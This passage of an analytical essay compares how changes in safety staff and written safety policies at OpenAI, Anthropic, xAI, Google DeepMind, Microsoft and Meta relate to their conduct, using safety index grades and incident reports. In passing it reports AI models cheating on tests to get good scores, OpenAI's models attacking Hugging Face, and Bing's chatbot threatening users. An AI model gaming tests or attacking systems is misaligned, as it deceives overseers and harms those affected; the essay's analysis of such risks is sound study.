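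California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations. The suit shows that a state official is willing to sue OpenAI over safety, but it doesn't alone show that the 2025 memorandum is enforceable, because California can sue companies under many laws.

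OpenAI's rules can have an effect even when outsiders don't enforce them. In August 2026 the company slowed Astra's development because its Preparedness Framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. But the company's models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and its leaders had their own reasons to be careful. Outside enforcement matters most when leaders want to go ahead and the rules require them to wait.

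Regulators also need to know what companies are doing. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed. A court can penalise a company for harm and deter further harm, but it can't easily stop a dangerous training run it doesn't know about. Christiano, now partly responsible for OpenAI's internal oversight, writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee's two formal delays count for little until OpenAI publishes what they were.

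## Staff changes and rule changes at other AI developers

OpenAI changed its safety staff and its written rules so often between 2024 and 2026 that researchers can't separate the effects of the two by studying OpenAI alone. Other developers make better comparisons. Microsoft and Meta ended teams but kept their rules, while Anthropic rewrote its rules and apparently kept most of its safety staff. The table groups the main cases by what changed and lists what followed.

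| | Written rules changed | Written rules stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff changed | xAI, 2025 to 2026: safety staff left or lost their jobs, and SpaceX bought the company; former employees described hardly any safety review. OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: shorter tests in 2025, more caution from July 2026 | Microsoft, October 2022 to March 2023: the company cut and then ended its ethics and society team; it later reported more staff in responsible AI. Meta, November 2023: the company split up its Responsible AI team; it released new safety tools a month later |
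| Safety staff changed little | Anthropic, February 2026: the company dropped its general promise to pause; METR later reviewed parts of its risk report. Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026: the company widened its safety framework but weakened its promise to pause | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, December 2025 to July 2026: no published safety framework and no widely reported staff change; their safety grades fell |

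Several cases don't fit neatly into their cells. Anthropic lost the head of one safety team in the same month it rewrote its policy. The bottom right cell is meant to hold companies where nothing changed, as a comparison, but it contains three Chinese developers whose safety staff outsiders know very little about.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for AI. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft then eliminated the rest of the team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The company kept its AI rules and the Office of Responsible AI, which writes them.

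Former members told Platformer that product teams often couldn't see how the office's principles applied to their work, and that their own job had been to explain this. If so, the same rules probably had less effect once the team was gone, as the staff hypothesis predicts. But Microsoft hadn't always followed the team's advice. Members had warned that an image generator could hurt living artists by imitating their work, and they said Microsoft launched it in test countries without the safeguards they proposed.

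The timing of the staff change is ambiguous too. Microsoft launched a chatbot version of its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, after the first cut and before the last. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations. The smaller team can be blamed for this only if the staff change is dated to October 2022 rather than March 2023. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting after the October reorganisation, in which a vice president told staff that Microsoft's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers. This favours the executive hypothesis, since a wish for speed could explain both the cuts and the hasty launch.

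Microsoft reported having about 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023 and more than 400 by the end of that year. Many did this work part-time, and they may not have done what the disbanded team did. Still, a company can end a safety team without reducing its total safety staff.

Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019. In November 2023 The Information reported that the company had split up the team, moving most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The next month Meta released free tools for testing the safety of language models, though work on them had presumably started before the split.

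In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, as had its chief ethicist. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A separate Responsible AI team might have objected, but nobody has shown that it would have. The case fits neither the staff hypothesis nor the rules hypothesis well, because Meta had a written rule and staff whose job was to check it, and they approved a bad rule.

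Both teams worked mainly on fairness, harmful content and product design. What happened to them is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would keep testing whether its models could help with biological weapons after losing the people who run those tests.

### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to adopt stricter safeguards before going further if a model became dangerous enough. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) included a promise to pause training if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, narrowed that promise to two situations.

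| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans whatever rivals do; stricter standards are only recommendations for the whole industry |
| Pausing | Pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needs better security, until that security is in place | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them |
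| Future safeguards | Fixed levels, with the higher ones mostly undefined | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and an outside trust | The same two people, but the board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals being risky too |
| Publication | Summaries of safety reports when a model comes out | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals |
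| Outside review | A roughly yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of the risk report if it covers a highly capable model and has important redactions |

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials finished.

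Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that it might be impossible for a developer to meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

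Its main argument was that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument is reasonable but hard to limit, because a developer can nearly always find a competitor that seems less careful. Anthropic tried to limit it by requiring approval from the board and the trust for any decision that depends on it. Under the old policy, executives only had to inform them.

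The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and seriously endangered the world. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that it was giving up that ability.

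Critics were mostly worried about the precedent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and welcomes the risk reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index*, for which seven experts graded nine developers. It reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause. Some of them may have done so before Anthropic did, so they may not all have been following its example.

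Anthropic's history includes one good piece of evidence for the rules hypothesis. By its own account, the company developed increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with the policy, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. But compliance also depended on the researchers who invented the filters, including Mrinank Sharma, the lead author of the January 2025 paper that introduced them.

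It is much harder to say how Anthropic's conduct changed when it dropped its promise in February 2026, because it might not have had to keep that promise for some time. Anthropic says it added a clarification in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations. If Anthropic pauses training under these terms, the pause will usually be evidence about its leaders or the staff who persuaded them, whereas under version 2.2 it could have been evidence that a rule worked.

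Version 3.4 also narrowed what staff can see. In February Anthropic promised to share complete risk reports with all employees who have ordinary clearance. Since July it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with a few redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

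### Who left Anthropic, and who was let in

Sharma left in February 2026, about two weeks before the new policy took effect. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, so the headline of NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* exaggerates his role. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organisation, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't name a decision that had caused this. He may have known that a weaker policy was coming, but it is equally possible that commercial pressure led to both his exit and the policy rewrite.

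Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was far more prominent, and his post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported his accusation that the companies were racing to build AI that improves itself. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, which makes it less likely that he was acting for money.

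But Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He was not on the safety staff, so Anthropic lost no safety testing or research when he left. Any effect his departure had on the company's safety conduct must have come from the publicity.

Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was shocked that someone could believe this and keep working there. Hubinger's reply suggests that some of the most worried people had stayed at Anthropic, and that a senior employee could publicly agree with a critic of the company. At OpenAI, three safety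 researchers lost their jobs the following month after a dispute over contacts with outsiders.

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. He urged developers to admit outside evaluators and share safety standards, and countries to coordinate. Anthropic made the "employee-like access" pledge that Altman then matched when the essay was published. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

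METR then published two external reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on 20 October about misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one on 5 November about automated research. In 2025 METR had already reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and agreed that the risk was very low. The written rule therefore mostly formalized what staff at both organizations were already doing, though it now makes the practice harder to abandon. In April Anthropic also gave the outside trust the power to request reviews and to approve the reviewers.

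Anthropic made pausing more discretionary and outside review more formal, so sorting it under "rules changed" hides that its rules changed in opposite directions. If its conduct improves in one area and worsens in the other, that could still fit the rules hypothesis quite well.

### Google DeepMind as a comparison

Among large Western developers, Google DeepMind comes closest to having kept its safety staff. Its AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. No one has since reported a safety team breakup there like the one at OpenAI, although Google could have moved people quietly.

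Yet Google DeepMind has also been late with a safety report, which critics of OpenAI attribute to the loss of safety staff. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the safety report about three weeks later. It defended the delay by arguing that the release was experimental. OpenAI had been just as late with its report on deep research the month before. Since the two companies had very different staffing, competition is a better explanation for the late reports than departures.

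The company has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of its models. But the Future of Life Institute advised it to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, and found it unclear whether anyone could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Having a stable safety staff doesn't seem to have kept the company from weakening its commitment to pausing.

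### xAI

xAI, Musk's company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, is the case that most resembles a safety team disappearing. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. He sued in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), and no court has yet tested his claim in public.

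Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, left xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Norman Mu, who led a safety team, left around the same time. A former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another source blamed Grok's turn towards sexual content partly on the company letting the safety team go, and said little or no safety review remained, according to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two cofounders announced their exits that week. It relies on The Verge's sources, so it isn't independent confirmation.

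MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reports that Musk answered that safety was everyone's job. This resembles the case for merging safety into research, and a company could make this approach work if each product team had its own testers and enough time. OpenAI named a senior executive to run its merged teams, but xAI doesn't appear to have done so. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in xAI's safety framework to release decisions. Ignoring a threshold therefore had no set consequence, so the framework was too weak to test the rules hypothesis.

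The departures from xAI are hard to interpret because nearly everyone senior left, and safety staff may have left no faster than other people. All 11 of the cofounders whom Musk had recruited had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). SpaceX had also bought the company in February, which changed its legal structure. Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). xAI belongs in the top left cell of the table because Musk was changing its staff and its structure at the same time, even though the reports about it concentrate on staff.

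### What the grades show

The safety index allows a rough before-and-after comparison between xAI and Google DeepMind. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December, and the later ones from July 2026. In the overall score, an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

| Domain | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
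|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.17 | 0.65 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Risk assessment | D | D− | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | F | F | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | C− | C− |
| Information sharing | C | D | C | B− |

xAI's score fell by 0.52 points and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. If xAI would otherwise have moved like Google DeepMind, its changes cost it about 0.45 points, or nearly half a letter grade. The pattern across domains looks plausible as well. Mu wrote when he left that his team had produced xAI's first risk management framework and its first model cards, and xAI's grades fell in safety frameworks and information sharing.

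The result depends heavily on the company chosen for the comparison, however.

| Comparison company | Change in its score | Implied effect on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | −0.74 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | +0.03 |

DeepSeek's score fell more than xAI's, although no loss of safety staff at DeepSeek was widely reported, so comparing the two would suggest that xAI's changes did no harm. Google DeepMind is probably a better comparison because it faces laws and competitors similar to xAI's, but it started with a much higher score and had a far larger parent company.

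Eight companies appear in both editions, and xAI had the second-largest fall. If its staff changes had made no difference, xAI would still have had a one in four chance of having one of the two largest falls, and a one in eight chance of having the largest. With so few companies, no result from this comparison could meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

The index also grew from 35 indicators to 37 between the editions, with both additions in current harms, and the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Grades for information sharing fell at six of the eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which fell by a full letter. xAI's fall there may therefore partly reflect stricter marking.

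If Kim is right, safety staff at xAI were already in trouble by September 2025, before the first set of grades, so the true starting point would be higher than 1.17. The later edition covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's merger of safety and research, and METR's reviews of Anthropic.

Experts can also grade only what they see. A company that loses the people who write its safety reports will get a lower grade for information sharing even if its models are no more dangerous. The grades will therefore tend to overstate the effect of losing staff who write for the public and fail to reflect the loss of other staff.

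Anthropic's grades show the risk of reading too much into any single domain. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− after it dropped its general promise to pause, although the institute advised it to reverse that decision. The experts may have given more weight to the new risk reports than to the loss of the promise. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, but OpenAI's grade in that domain also fell.

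Tests of the models give yet another ranking. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results on how often models cheat to get a good score, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI did best despite its many departures, while Google DeepMind, which has the most stable safety staff, did worse than xAI. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't Google's strongest model, and two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its cofounder Zico Kolter also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's good result needs independent confirmation.

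### Causes that affect staff and rules together

Competition is the most serious alternative explanation, since it can both make a developer loosen its rules and drive worried employees away. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement. The competitive pressure continued in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of AI ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer that has just lost the lead has a reason to rush its tests even if its safety teams haven't changed.

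More capable models can instead lead developers to release more cautiously. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had just weakened its rules and OpenAI was about to reorganise its staff, but both released models more cautiously because of these requests, which were unrelated to either change. Only developers with very capable models get such requests, so comparing them with smaller companies overstates how careful their staff and rules make them.

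Incidents also affect both staffing and rules. People around the world were outraged when users had Grok digitally undress real people, and regulators in Europe responded. An executive might react to such a scandal by hiring safety staff, dismissing the ones he blames or rewriting a policy, and his company's grade might fall whatever he does. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so the scandal can't have lowered that grade, but it may have influenced the experts' view of how Musk runs the company.

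Executives are the hardest of these causes to control for. Musk changed xAI's staff, structure and products within a few months, and Microsoft's leaders wanted to move quickly when the company cut its ethics team. A statistical model that included staff, rules, competition, capability, incidents and executives would have to estimate six effects and a starting level from only eight companies, so it would fit almost any set of grades.

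A better test would need a change that executives didn't choose. California's law on frontier AI comes close, because it made all large developers publish safety frameworks at about the same time. If staff matter more than rules, developers with stable safety teams should increasingly differ in conduct from those that have lost theirs, even under the same law. If a rival hired away most of a developer's safety team, that would provide a similar test, this time of a change in staff, because the developer would lose them without having decided to care less about safety.
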